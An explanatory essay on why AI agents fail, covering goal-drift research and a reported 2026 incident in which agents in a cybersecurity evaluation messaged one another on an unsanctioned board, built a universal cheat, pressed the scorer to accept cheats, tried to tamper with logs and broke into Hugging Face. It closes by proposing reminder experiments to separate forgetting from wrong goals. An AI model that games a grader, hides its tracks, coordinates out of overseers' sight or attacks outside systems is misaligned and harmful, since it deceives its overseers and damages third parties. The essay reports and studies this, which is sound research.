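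Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned objective. In 2025, Arike and colleagues tested for it by giving agents a goal in their instructions and then exposing them to pressure towards competing objectives. All the models drifted to some degree, though the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with the models' growing tendency to repeat patterns in their context as it lengthened. An agent can therefore move steadily in one direction because it imitates its own recent actions, without having adopted a new goal.

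Investigators can also read the transcripts to find out why an agent acted. The most detailed public example concerns a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two employees of METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

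Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scorer, the program that grades their work, to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

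Counting the agents that joined could not have shown this. If each agent counts as a run, the misbehaviour rate is about 58% and error-incoherence is about 42%, which suggests a mix of consistency and chance. That calculation is doubtful, though, because the agents read one another's messages and so were not independent. The shared board also weakens Johnston's argument that a randomly chosen goal wouldn't last, since an agent could take up a project that others had begun days earlier.

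The transcripts also show that some of the variation came from agents judging the situation differently. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that concluded, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it", and didn't take part. According to a comment on the report, another agent had uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face but vetoed a plan to deceive people.

The incident was unlike the French-poetry accident in the 2026 paper, since hundreds of agents worked for days towards a common end. But it was close to reward hacking, which Hägele and colleagues had named in that paper as a reason for greater concern. Transcripts are also imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually led to an action, and the model may write differently if it expects someone to read that reasoning.

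A more direct test would check whether the agent had lost track of an instruction. Researchers would stop a failed run just before the harmful action, repeat the instruction at the end of the context as a reminder, and let the model continue many times from there. They would do the same without the reminder, and again with a neutral text of equal length, to check that the interruption alone didn't change the behaviour. If the harmful action followed in 40 of 100 ordinary continuations but only 5 of 100 with the reminder, most of these failures probably happened because the agent lost track of the instruction. Another variant would let the agent ask for missing information before it acts, since some harmful actions may happen because the context lacked relevant facts.

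Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the failures in the 2026 study or on the attacks. AISI gave its clearer instructions at the start of the runs, so it tested for ambiguity and not for forgetting. Failures that persisted after a reminder wouldn't prove that the model had a wrong goal. In Laban and colleagues' simulated conversations, repeating the whole instruction at the end did not fully restore GPT-4o's performance, even on harmless tasks. An agent's own earlier mistakes would also still be in its context after the reminder, so researchers would have to remove them before they could attribute the remaining failures to a goal.
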